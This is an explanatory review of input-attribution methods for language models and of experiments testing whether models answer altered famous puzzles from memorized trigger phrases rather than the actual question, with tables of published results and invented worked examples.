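Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid an invented password in a long text. Their prompts start with general instructions, continue with unrelated prose that contains the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", and end with a question about the password. Since the place doesn't exist, a model that answers "Yin" must have taken the word from this sentence. After checking that the model answered correctly, the researchers computed the *hit ratio*, the share of the total attribution score that falls on the instructions, the password sentence and the question. Ideally it would be close to 100%.

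Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing methods. Four appeared above in some form: gradient × input, attention rollout, AT2 and Shapley values, which they tested in a sampled version called TokenSHAP. The others were gradient norm, which uses only the size of the gradient; AtMan, which manipulates the attention to each token; and TDD, which uses next-token distributions. The table gives hit ratios for Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. It includes their proposed method, ABO, but leaves out rollout, which appears only in a chart.

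| Method | Hit ratio at 1,000 tokens, % | Hit ratio at 4,000 tokens, % |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.50 | 1.88 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 |
| Gradient × input | 12.20 | 1.68 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 3.37 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 5.24 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 |

Every existing method gave irrelevant text more than 75% of the score at 1,000 tokens and more than 90% at 4,000. Much of that share went to sentence breaks and common words such as "the" and "of".

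These figures look worse than they are because a hit ratio adds up the scores of all irrelevant tokens, however small each one is. The top row implies that the relevant parts contain about 75 tokens at either length. On that basis, AT2 scored the average relevant token about 3.3 times as high as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and about 3.7 times as high at 4,000. Its hit ratio fell because the longer prompt had more than four times as many irrelevant tokens. Gradient × input did get worse. Its average relevant token scored 1.7 times as high as the average irrelevant one in the shorter prompt but only 0.9 times as high in the longer one, which is slightly worse than giving every token the same score.

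Zhang and colleagues also write that more than half of the score goes to irrelevant text in prompts of only 100 tokens. This would make the scores hard to trust on short prompts such as riddles, but their chart starts at 500 tokens, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. If a 100-token prompt contained the same 75 relevant tokens, giving every token the same score would produce a hit ratio of 75%.

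ABO (Attention Bias Optimization) adds an adjustable number to the model's attention to each token. It searches for the numbers that make the answer most likely, with a penalty for raising too many of them, and uses these numbers as the scores. Zhang and colleagues claim an improvement of 10 to 30% over existing methods, and ABO is well ahead in the table, although most of its score still goes to irrelevant text. However, the search finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, so a trigger phrase that has already had its full effect might get a low score even though it caused the answer.

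### One decisive example among ten

Retrieving a password takes no reasoning, but *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks in which a model has to infer a rule from examples. In one task, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean either that two letters are added or that the number of letters is doubled. A single example, "vvv → vvvvv", fits only the rule of adding two. The model then has to complete "i →". The right answer is "iii", while doubling would give "ii". This task is closer to an altered puzzle than the password test because one small part of the prompt determines which of two answers is right.

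The researchers built five tasks of this type and a simple lookup task, and tested six open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Most prompts in the main experiment contained ten examples, nine ambiguous and one decisive. An attribution counted as successful if the decisive example had one of the two highest scores, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

Removing one example at a time generally worked best. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours this method, because they chose tasks that cannot be solved without the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, plain gradient norm was usually the best and integrated gradients the worst, although the latter were invented as an improvement. Averaged attention weights mostly did badly. No method worked well on three of the tasks.

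The gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, so a researcher who validates one on a small open model can't assume that it will work on a big one. Even the largest model tested was far smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Asking the model which example had helped it most worked better on larger models, at least in some tasks.

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of prompt length. When Ye and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 100, the gradient methods found the decisive example about as often or more often, even though the odds of finding it by chance fell. But they measured only whether that example ranked near the top. An example can stay near the top even as a growing number of irrelevant examples together account for most of the total score.

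The most useful result for puzzles is that removal can fail to identify the decisive example when the model already follows the correct rule by default. In one task, the model had to pick either the letter at a certain position or the letter that differed from the rest. Without the decisive example, Gemma-2-2B, Google's small open model, was right 98.0% of the time when position was the correct rule and 0.5% of the time when it was not, so it was using position by default. Removing the decisive example therefore changed little when position was correct, and that example got the top score in only 56.0% of all cases. In the task about adding or doubling, where the default was weaker, the decisive example got the top score in 92.2% of cases.

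Ye and colleagues treat the low figure as a limitation of the method, but the method may have been right. If the model would have given the same answer without the example, then the example made no difference to the answer, even if a careful reasoner would have needed it. The benchmark's "ground truth" describes what the task requires, and treating it as the correct attribution assumes that the model solved the task that way.

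The same ambiguity can arise with the surgeon riddle. If a model answers "mother" to almost any story about a surgeon and an injured boy, removing "my son" will not change the answer. The score of zero is then correct, but redundant trigger phrases would also produce a zero, so the score doesn't reveal that the model has a default answer. The study is also less informative about puzzles than its design suggests, because Ye and colleagues trained the models on the tasks beforehand and excluded every wrong answer, and research on altered puzzles especially needs attributions for wrong answers.

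### When random scores win

Tests that perturb the input also have problems. One widely used pair of tests keeps or removes each word at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution score. *Sufficiency* measures how well the model's output is preserved when mostly high-scoring words remain, and *comprehensiveness* measures how much the output changes when mostly high-scoring words are removed.

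Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can do well on such tests just by giving high scores to many words. (Decoder-only models produce text one token at a time, like the chatbots discussed here.) On film reviews, integrated gradients kept 18 words on average, while random scoring kept 80. Random scoring reached a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients, and beat every real method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

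To make the comparison fair, they raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average comes out at a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the number of words. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, and the researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

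After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, as they should. But no real method was clearly the best, and on comprehensiveness the random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods ranked the top words badly or whether the models needed more context to do the task. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use these scores to find the two or three phrases that produced a wrong answer. The tasks were sentiment classification, questions about passages and open-ended writing, so the figures may differ for riddles.

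### Saturation, broken prompts and replacement text

Several of these failures have general causes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of interventions and those interventions are valid. Masking a word is valid if the model saw masked text during training. Gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which need not match the effect of changing a whole word. Methods that remove words fail the second because they run the model on text unlike its training text.

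The gradient problem is at its worst under *saturation*, where an input has already had its full effect and a small change to it does nothing. The invented surgeon example had this property, since either trigger phrase was enough. A confident answer causes saturation too, if the target is a plain probability. With only two possible answers and a contrastive score of $C$, the probability of the memorized answer and its gradient are

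$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}, \qquad \frac{dP}{dC} = P(1-P)$$

At $P = 0.5$ the gradient is 0.25, and at $P = 0.999$ it is about 0.001. Removal has the same problem. If removing a phrase lowers $C$ from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, but if it lowers $C$ from 7 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.993. Using $C$ as the target avoids this, because the change is 2 in both cases, but it doesn't help with flat regions inside the network.

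Deletion can also change the output just by breaking the text, as with "Monday" in the cowboy riddle. Instead of deleting a word, Huang and Chan replace the numbers that represent it with zeros, but they concede that the result may still be unlike any natural text.

Attribution scores can also be too low. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attributions by removing the selected sentences from the input, and found that this had a limited effect because models can write plausible text from memory. This seems especially likely with famous puzzles. If a researcher deletes the goat from the river-crossing puzzle, a model that has seen the puzzle thousands of times may respond as if the goat were still there. The goat would then get a low score, even though the model's answer depends on it.

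Replacement words avoid the broken grammar, but the choice of words can even reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the altered cowboy riddle has a contrastive score of 2 in favour of the answer about the horse. The other numbers here are invented too:

| Replacement for "Monday" | Contrastive score afterwards | Resulting score for "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| "a later day" | 1.8 | 0.2 |
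| "Sunday" | 5 | −3 |

One could conclude from these numbers that "Monday" weakly opposes the memorized answer, weakly supports it or strongly opposes it. None of the scores is wrong, but a score is hard to interpret without its replacement text. Integrated gradients scores are likewise hard to interpret without their baseline. In all six tasks on Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues found the decisive example more often with a baseline of zeros than with one of padding tokens.

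### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that part of this trouble is unavoidable for methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, or the average output if the method uses an average as its baseline. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. Such scores can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model would behave if the input changed. This result applies to any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks.

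An example with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 4 at the real input, and keeps rising beyond it. Another's rises from 0 to 5, then falls to 4 at the real input and keeps falling. Completeness requires a score of 4 in both cases. But increasing the input slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. If the second model's output had fallen to 0 at the real input, the score would be 0 even though the model is highly sensitive to that input. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore warn against taking a score of zero to mean that the model ignores a feature.

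The result is narrower than the title suggests. The theorem concerns what scores can guarantee across a whole class of models, so they may still be informative for some models in that class. It doesn't apply to linear models or rule out using gradients to predict the effect of very small changes. The accompanying experiments used tabular data and images, so they don't show how often language models behave this badly.

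The theorem does not rule out testing the model by running it again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than more complex attribution methods. For example, the question of how much "Monday" matters has no single answer, but two runs can show whether replacing it with "Sunday" makes the horse answer more likely for a given model and prompt.

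*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result, which is more pessimistic in that scores for separate features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. This is a theoretical reason to score phrases instead of single words, although someone still has to choose the right groups.

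### Which faults matter for a short puzzle

A riddle of fifty to a hundred words avoids some of these faults. It doesn't contain thousands of irrelevant tokens that could absorb the score, so the results for long prompts matter little here. A researcher can divide it into about ten phrases, which also helps when the meaning depends on several words together. In one film review that Huang and Chan discuss, the decisive phrase was "very little positive", but several methods picked out "positive" alone or words near it.

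With only ten phrases, it is also practical to test every combination directly. Saturation then matters much less because the analysis doesn't have to rely on gradients. Gradients can still help choose which phrases to test if running the model on every combination would take too much compute.

The choice of replacement text remains the most serious problem. In a short riddle, every phrase carries a large part of the story, so removing one damages the text more than removing a sentence from a long document. Running more combinations doesn't solve this, because a prompt with five phrases missing is even less natural than one with a single phrase missing. It is safer to use several replacements that each leave a well-formed text, and to trust the sign of a score only if it stays the same across them. If the score for "Monday" changed sign, as in the invented example, the only firm finding would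 be the effect of replacing "Monday" with "Sunday".

The model's memory is nearly as big a problem, and it affects famous puzzles more than the texts used in most attribution research. The model may fill a gap in the prompt from memory, or it may have a default answer that hardly depends on any phrase in the prompt. Both lead to low scores for phrases that look like obvious triggers, and a short prompt doesn't make either less likely.

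## What result would show that the model answered the trigger phrase and not the question?

Suppose a researcher avoids these faults, obtains a faithful attribution for the altered surgeon riddle, and finds that "surgeon" has the highest score. To conclude that the model answered a familiar phrase and not the question, the researcher needs evidence that the trigger phrases drive the answer and separate evidence that the altered detail has little effect on it.

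The heatmap's emphasis on "surgeon" doesn't establish that the model answered the trigger phrase, because the question is who the surgeon is, and a model that understood the riddle perfectly would also depend on that word. Nor does a dim "is the boy's father" prove that the model overlooked the detail. The altered riddle also has the mother die in the crash, so removing one of these clues leaves the other in place.

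Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, that a runaway trolley was heading "away" from five people tied to the track, and asked whether it was true or false that "You should not pull the lever". In the classic trolley problem, the trolley is heading towards the five people and pulling the lever saves them. Here nobody needs saving, so the answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP found that the two occurrences of "trolley" counted most heavily against the correct answer. SPEX, which scores groups of words, found a group of four that did so jointly: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

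Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original problem. This is plausible, but they don't discuss the score of "away", the altered detail. A model that answered correctly would also have to process "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", so finding that these words matter doesn't explain the mistake.

### Four explanations for the same wrong answer

If the altered riddle has the cowboy ride out on Monday and a model still answers that his horse is named Sunday, there are at least four possible explanations.

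The model may have ignored the detail. Changing "Monday" back to "Sunday" should then leave the contrastive score where it was.

If the detail had an effect that other words outweighed, changing "Monday" back to "Sunday" should clearly raise the score, even though the model answers with the horse both times. A series of small changes shows this better than a single swap. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks models whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where the car has to be present, and to a coffee shop. It varies the distance to each in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If the purpose of the trip settled the answer, a model would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. If the purpose were only one influence among several, the preference for walking would fade with distance for both destinations, and the car wash curve would have the same shape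 as the coffee shop curve but lie lower.

A researcher could run a similar test on the puzzle about the hungry lions by shortening their fast from three years to three months, then three weeks, then three days. A flat curve would mean that the length of the fast had no effect on the model, and a curve that fell but stayed above zero would mean that the effect was too small to change the answer.

The model may also have treated the detail as a mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits multiplies month by month. In the altered version, the pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, read the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and applied the usual growth pattern. If this explanation is right, a note that the wording is intentional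 should increase the detail's influence on the answer. When Yan and colleagues added such a note, it helped only a little on average, but it could still make a large difference on particular puzzles.

A model could treat a phrase as a likely mistake because it is odd in any context, like "randomly pick the clockwise direction", or because it differs from a text the model learned well in training. Retelling the puzzle in unfamiliar words should remove only the second cause.

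Finally, the model may have a default answer, such as "mother" for any story about a surgeon and an injured boy, or "switch" for any offer to switch. Changing the trigger phrases or the detail would then make little difference to its answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) checks for such defaults in the trolley problem in several ways. One prompt describes the situation instead of opening with "You know the Trolley Problem", since naming the problem may call up a trained response. Another asks for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", in case the order of the options affects the choice.

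### Crossing the wording with the detail

Two of these explanations, the ignored detail and the default answer, predict that changing the detail in the familiar puzzle has no effect. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to test the same problem in unfamiliar wording. This gives four prompts, since each wording can have the original or the altered detail. The contrastive score compares the same two answers in all four, even where the memorized answer is correct. The scores below are invented.

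| Wording | Original detail | Altered detail | Effect of the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | +5 | +4 | −1 |
| Unfamiliar | +1 | −3 | −4 |

In unfamiliar wording, the model prefers the right answer both times, so it can solve the problem and use the detail. The alteration lowers the score by 4 there but by only 1 in the familiar wording. The familiar wording therefore suppresses the effect of the detail by 3:

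$$[C(\text{familiar, altered}) - C(\text{familiar, original})] - [C(\text{unfamiliar, altered}) - C(\text{unfamiliar, original})] = -1 - (-4) = 3$$

Suppression explains only part of the error in this example. If the detail had kept its full effect of −4 in the familiar wording, the score would have fallen from +5 to +1, and the memorized answer would still have been about 2.7 times as likely as the correct one. The familiar wording also raises the score by 4 with the original detail, which is enough to offset the alteration. Both parts of the claim therefore hold here, since the wording drives the answer and also reduces the altered detail's effect.

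The four explanations predict different patterns, again with invented scores:

| Explanation | Familiar, original | Familiar, altered | Unfamiliar, original | Unfamiliar, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording makes the model ignore the detail | +5 | +5 | +1 | −3 |
| Other words outweigh the detail | +5 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| The model takes the detail for a mistake | +5 | +4, or +1 with a note that the wording is intentional | +1 | −3 |
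| The model has a default answer | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Real results will probably be mixtures, like the worked example. The scores of +5, +4, +1 and −3 also fit a model that treats the alteration as a likely mistake, so the table includes the note as a further test. If the model prefers the wrong answer in the unfamiliar altered version but does well on the unfamiliar original, the altered problem may be too hard for it. Its failure on the famous version is then weak evidence of memorization.

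One attribution map cannot provide this evidence because it covers only one of the four prompts. Another model might score +5, +4, +1 and 0. The alteration lowers its score by 1 in either wording, so the familiar wording doesn't suppress the detail's effect, and the model just makes little use of the detail in both wordings. But the two models could still have identical maps for the familiar altered puzzle, with a score of −1 for the detail.

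Methods that score groups of words come closer, since they can measure whether a trigger phrase changes the effect of the detail. SPEX needs thousands of model runs for this with its standard settings, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) describes a successor that needs about ten times fewer. For a short riddle, a researcher can skip these shortcuts and run every combination of phrases. But removing phrases leaves gaps in the story, whereas an unfamiliar retelling is complete and keeps the same question.

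Percentages could mislead, because they hardly change when a model is confident. Suppose the alteration lowered the score by 4 in both wordings, from +5 to +1 in the familiar one and from +1 to −3 in the unfamiliar one. If only the two answers are possible, the share of memorized answers would fall by 26 percentage points in the familiar wording and 68 in the unfamiliar one. That difference would look like suppression when there was none.

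Researchers have used similar designs. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each to make it trivial. For 64 of the trivial versions, they also wrote one with the same logic in a new setting. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so the answer is yes, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. In the new setting, the chameleons become 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who change teams by the same rule.

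All the models did better in the new setting than on the edited famous puzzle, which is good evidence that the familiar wording does harm. But the set doesn't include the original puzzle in the new setting. In the invented example, this would mean knowing the scores of +5, +4 and −3 but not +1. We could see the difference of 7 between the two altered versions, but we couldn't tell that 4 of it comes from the general pull of the wording and 3 from suppression of the detail.

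The missing version of the chameleon puzzle would be easy to write. With 31, 33 and 35 fans, the answer is still no. These numbers leave three different remainders when divided by 3, as do 13, 15 and 17. Every meeting lowers two groups by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the remainders stay different. For everyone to support one team, the other two groups would both have to reach zero, which would give them the same remainder.

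### What to score when the answer is long

A researcher can ask for the minimum number of crossings and compare the probabilities of "7" and "1", instead of scoring a whole crossing plan. The researcher should also record the probability of other numbers. Some models proposed five crossings for the farmer with two chickens, which this comparison alone would have missed.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wanted to find out whether extra structure would help the models, so they rewrote 43 of their more open-ended variants to narrow the range of possible answers, for example by offering three candidates. If rewriting a puzzle to have a short answer makes the model get it right, the attribution will explain that success instead of the original error. A researcher therefore has to check that the model still gets the rewritten puzzle wrong.

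Another method keeps the question unchanged and supplies the start of the reply. Li and colleagues added "Final:" after the prompt and compared the log-probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. For each word, they summed the probabilities of the different ways to split it into tokens, such as with and without a leading space. The same comparison works for "switch" and "stay" in the Monty Hall problem. But it measures the answer the model would give immediately, which may differ from the one it would reach after writing out an argument.

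The number most associated with the Monty Hall problem, 2/3, also does not work as a target. It is the chance of winning the car by switching, but in the golden sheep version staying wins with the same probability. A model that recites the famous argument and a model that solves the new problem may therefore both write "2/3", so the score has to be based on which action the model recommends.

If the answer can only be judged from the full reply, the researcher can sample many replies to each prompt and ask a yes-or-no question about each reply, such as "Does the plan take the goat across first and then return for the others?" The target is then the share of "yes" answers. The question must be the same for all four prompts so that the shares are comparable.

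### Spans, samples and controls

It is better to mark the trigger phrases and the altered detail before running the model, because a researcher who has already seen the heatmap can easily find a reason to call its brightest word a trigger. A simple rule could define trigger phrases as the distinctive phrases that appear in most published versions of the puzzle, and the altered detail as everything that differs from those versions. Li and colleagues took similar precautions by fixing their final set of questions before any model had answered them and registering their main analysis in advance.

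How many runs the test needs depends on the target. The log-probability after a fixed opening such as "Final:" doesn't vary by chance from run to run, so repeating the same prompt adds nothing. The uncertainty comes from the choice of words, and Li and colleagues used six phrasings of each question for this reason. Sampled replies do vary, and the two-by-two comparison combines the errors of four percentages. With $n$ replies per prompt, its standard error is at most

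$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.25}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 30 replies and 5 points with 400. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* used 1,000 replies per prompt for its main comparison and 100 for each variant. More replies to one riddle only make the result for that riddle more precise, so a claim about famous puzzles in general needs many puzzles.

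The test also needs edits that should make no difference. Any change to a famous text might make the model less likely to give the familiar answer, whatever the new words mean. In one of Li and colleagues' questions, a clause explains that a couch is "far too heavy to carry". The control version replaces this with a clause of similar length about the couch's light gray fabric cover. For the river crossing, the control could mention the colour of the boat. If this changed the score as much as the compartments did, we could not infer from the effect of the compartments whether the model had responded to their meaning.

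*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) applies the same general approach to false-belief tasks, which test whether someone can tell what another person wrongly believes. It makes small, targeted changes to prompts that models get wrong, to find out which aspect of the prompt causes the errors.

### The test applied to two puzzles

The table gives four possible prompts for each puzzle. The unfamiliar stories are new examples.

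| Wording and detail | River crossing | Monty Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, original | A farmer's boat holds him and one of the wolf, goat and cabbage. Answer: 7 | The doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a golden sheep. The contestant wants the car. Answer: switch |
| Familiar, altered | The boat has "three secure separate compartments". Answer: 1 | The contestant wants the golden sheep. Answer: stay |
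| Unfamiliar, original | A technician's lift holds her and one of three canisters. Unless she is present, one canister reacts with either of the others. Answer: 7 | Three crates hold a violin, an ordinary clock and a rare clock. A buyer wants the violin. Answer: switch |
| Unfamiliar, altered | The lift has three sealed compartments. Answer: 1 | The buyer wants the rare clock. Answer: stay |

The river crossing suits this design because the answers are the same two numbers throughout. The researcher can then replace the trigger phrases in the familiar altered version, one at a time and all together, for example by swapping the wolf, goat and cabbage for other animals and goods with the same conflicts. If the score falls only when all the phrases change, they are redundant triggers.

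For the Monty Hall variant, the table keeps the golden sheep in both familiar versions and changes only what the contestant wants. Whenever the first door hides the golden sheep, the other closed door hides the car, so a contestant who wants the sheep should stay and one who wants the car should switch. The two versions therefore differ by only a few words, but the extra sentences about sheep make even the "original" version less familiar. The researcher should also include the standard puzzle, to see how much those sentences weaken the model's tendency to give the standard answer.

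Unfamiliar wording may also fail to hide the puzzle. A model could still connect a story about three crates and an assistant who knowingly opens one to Monty Hall, even with none of the usual words. One check is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, which known puzzle the story resembles. For the familiar wording, Fascendini and colleagues used a stricter check, giving models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. Success shows that a model has memorized the text, but a model that fails may still have memorized the answer.

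### Running many tests automatically

Writing and checking these versions by hand takes time. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system from the Anthropic Fellows Program that uses language models to do similar work on a large scale. CHIVE samples 30 replies to each prompt from the model under study. Another model looks for unexpected behaviour in the replies and writes a fixed yes-or-no question that defines it. An investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new replies each time and measures how the share of "yes" answers changes. Finally, a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

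In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave 9 as the highest value, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating model renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The original names acted like trigger phrases in an altered puzzle, because Gemma relied on the familiar kind of function they suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

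An investigation by Claude Opus 4.6 costs one to two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues also filter out edits that change several things at once and edits whose effect does not recur when another agent repeats them. They treat only the measured changes as reliable, because the written explanations may be partly wrong. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the system on 4,000 more prompts. As a safeguard, the model that describes each edit is not told what effect the edit had.

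Karvonen and colleagues drew their prompts mainly from real conversations with chatbots, but their system accepts prompts from any source, including altered puzzles. The investigating model would have to write all four versions of a puzzle, instead of choosing edits as it goes along, as it normally does. The measure would also have to be more sensitive. In their evaluation, an edit counts as having an effect if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change is 15 points or less. In the invented example, the alteration lowers the familiar score from +5 to +4, which lowers the rate from 99.3% to 98.2%. Even a fall from +8 to +4 would change the rate by less than 2 points, so the system would classify a strongly outweighed detail as one that the model had ignored.

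## What have experiments on the wording of the question found?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run input attribution over a set of altered famous puzzles. Kang and colleagues applied it to one altered trolley problem, and Tan and colleagues applied it to failures on four general benchmarks. The researchers who collected dozens of altered puzzles graded the answers but did not score how much each part of the prompt contributed to them. The evidence about trigger phrases comes from experiments that reword whole puzzles and from an attribution study of a newer trick question about a car wash.

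Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which features of their riddles cause the errors. They plan to ask models to write altered riddles of their own and explain what makes a text riddle-like. The features the models name may not be the ones that changed their answers, so rewording "How is this possible?" in the existing pairs would be a more direct test.

In their data, better recall of a riddle was associated with lower accuracy on its altered version (odds ratio 0.76, where 1 would mean no relation). Memory of the specific text therefore seems to play a part, since recall of the particular riddle shouldn't matter if stock questions alone caused the errors. But the riddles that models can recite may be the most typical ones, with more of the genre's usual phrases, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations.

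### Trivial puzzles in a new setting

Malek and colleagues deliberately changed the wording of puzzles, for example by turning chameleons into football fans. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on their 97 famous puzzles and the trivial versions, and on the 64 puzzles whose trivial versions they also moved to a new setting. A dash means they report no result.

| Model | 97 originals | 97 trivial versions | 64 originals | 64 trivial versions | Same 64 in a new setting |
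|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | – | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
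| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the trivial versions, by 13 points for o3 and 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The paper's text gives this range as 9.1 to 54 points, which does not match its own table.)

The new setting tests the trigger phrases directly because it replaces them all at once, so redundant phrases can't hide one another's effects. It also keeps the logic of the trivial version in a well-formed story. However, the comparison doesn't show which phrase was responsible.

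All nine models did better in the new setting. On average, they scored about 16 points lower on the trivial versions than on the originals, and the new setting recovered about 11 of those points. The evidence for any single model is weak. For example, o3's gain of 5 points is only about three puzzles. The agreement among the models is also limited evidence, because they all answered the same 64 puzzles and a few unusual ones could have affected every score. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, drafted the new settings, which the researchers then checked and sometimes edited.

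Familiar wording can't explain every mistake, either, because the models still got between 20% and 52% of these supposedly obvious questions wrong in the new setting. They may have recognized some of the puzzles anyway, since the football fans change teams by the same rule that the chameleons follow. Other mistakes may be unrelated to the original puzzles.

Malek and colleagues also read the solutions for *context corruption*, their term for wrong or superfluous material, such as an assumption or reasoning step, that a model inappropriately recalled from the original puzzle or its solution. They call the extreme case "delirium", where the answer is wrong and the solution is nearly identical to the original's. They left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer. In the table, the number of wrong answers is calculated from the accuracy on the 97 trivial versions, and the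 other columns are the researchers' counts.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong, with recalled material | Of these, near-copies of the original solution | Right, with recalled material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 73 | 40 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 52 | 36 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64 | 54 | 25 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 51 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 37 | 14 | 4 |
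| GPT-4o | 78 | 63 | 31 | 13 |
| o1 | 39 | 32 | 22 | 6 |

Across the eight models, 82% of the wrong answers contained recalled material, and 45% nearly copied the original solution. These shares are more informative than accuracy alone because they separate errors that draw on the original puzzle from other errors. However, they rest on the judgement of four annotators who knew the originals, and they describe where an answer's content came from, not which words in the prompt triggered the recall.

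The last column shows why it is risky to rely on final answers. Of GPT-4o's 19 correct answers, 13 contained material from the original puzzle. One of o1's correct answers, to the trivial chameleon puzzle, follows the proof for the original, which tracks a quantity that stays the same, modulo 3, at every meeting. This quantity rules out a single colour in the original but not in the trivial version, so o1 concluded that a single colour must be possible there. That doesn't follow, because the absence of one obstacle doesn't prove that the chameleons can all become one colour.

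### The same logic without the famous words

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, ran the converse experiment, keeping the logic of two famous puzzles but replacing familiar words. In both puzzles, "Einstein" and "Zebra", the solver fills in a five-by-five grid using clues such as which pet owner drinks coffee. In some versions they replaced items with others of the same kind, such as "yellow" with "azure", and in others they replaced whole categories, such as drinks with hobbies. These changes don't affect the deductions, so a solver who works from the clues should do equally well on every version.

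GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the original Einstein grid almost perfectly. When Beyer and Reed replaced all five categories, both models got nearly 20% of cells right, the score expected from placing items at random within the right rows. They did about as badly when only the items within the categories changed. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy declined only when more than two categories were replaced. Scores on the Zebra puzzle were lower overall and also fell as more words changed. But most models did better on a uniformly reworded Zebra puzzle than on the text found on the internet.

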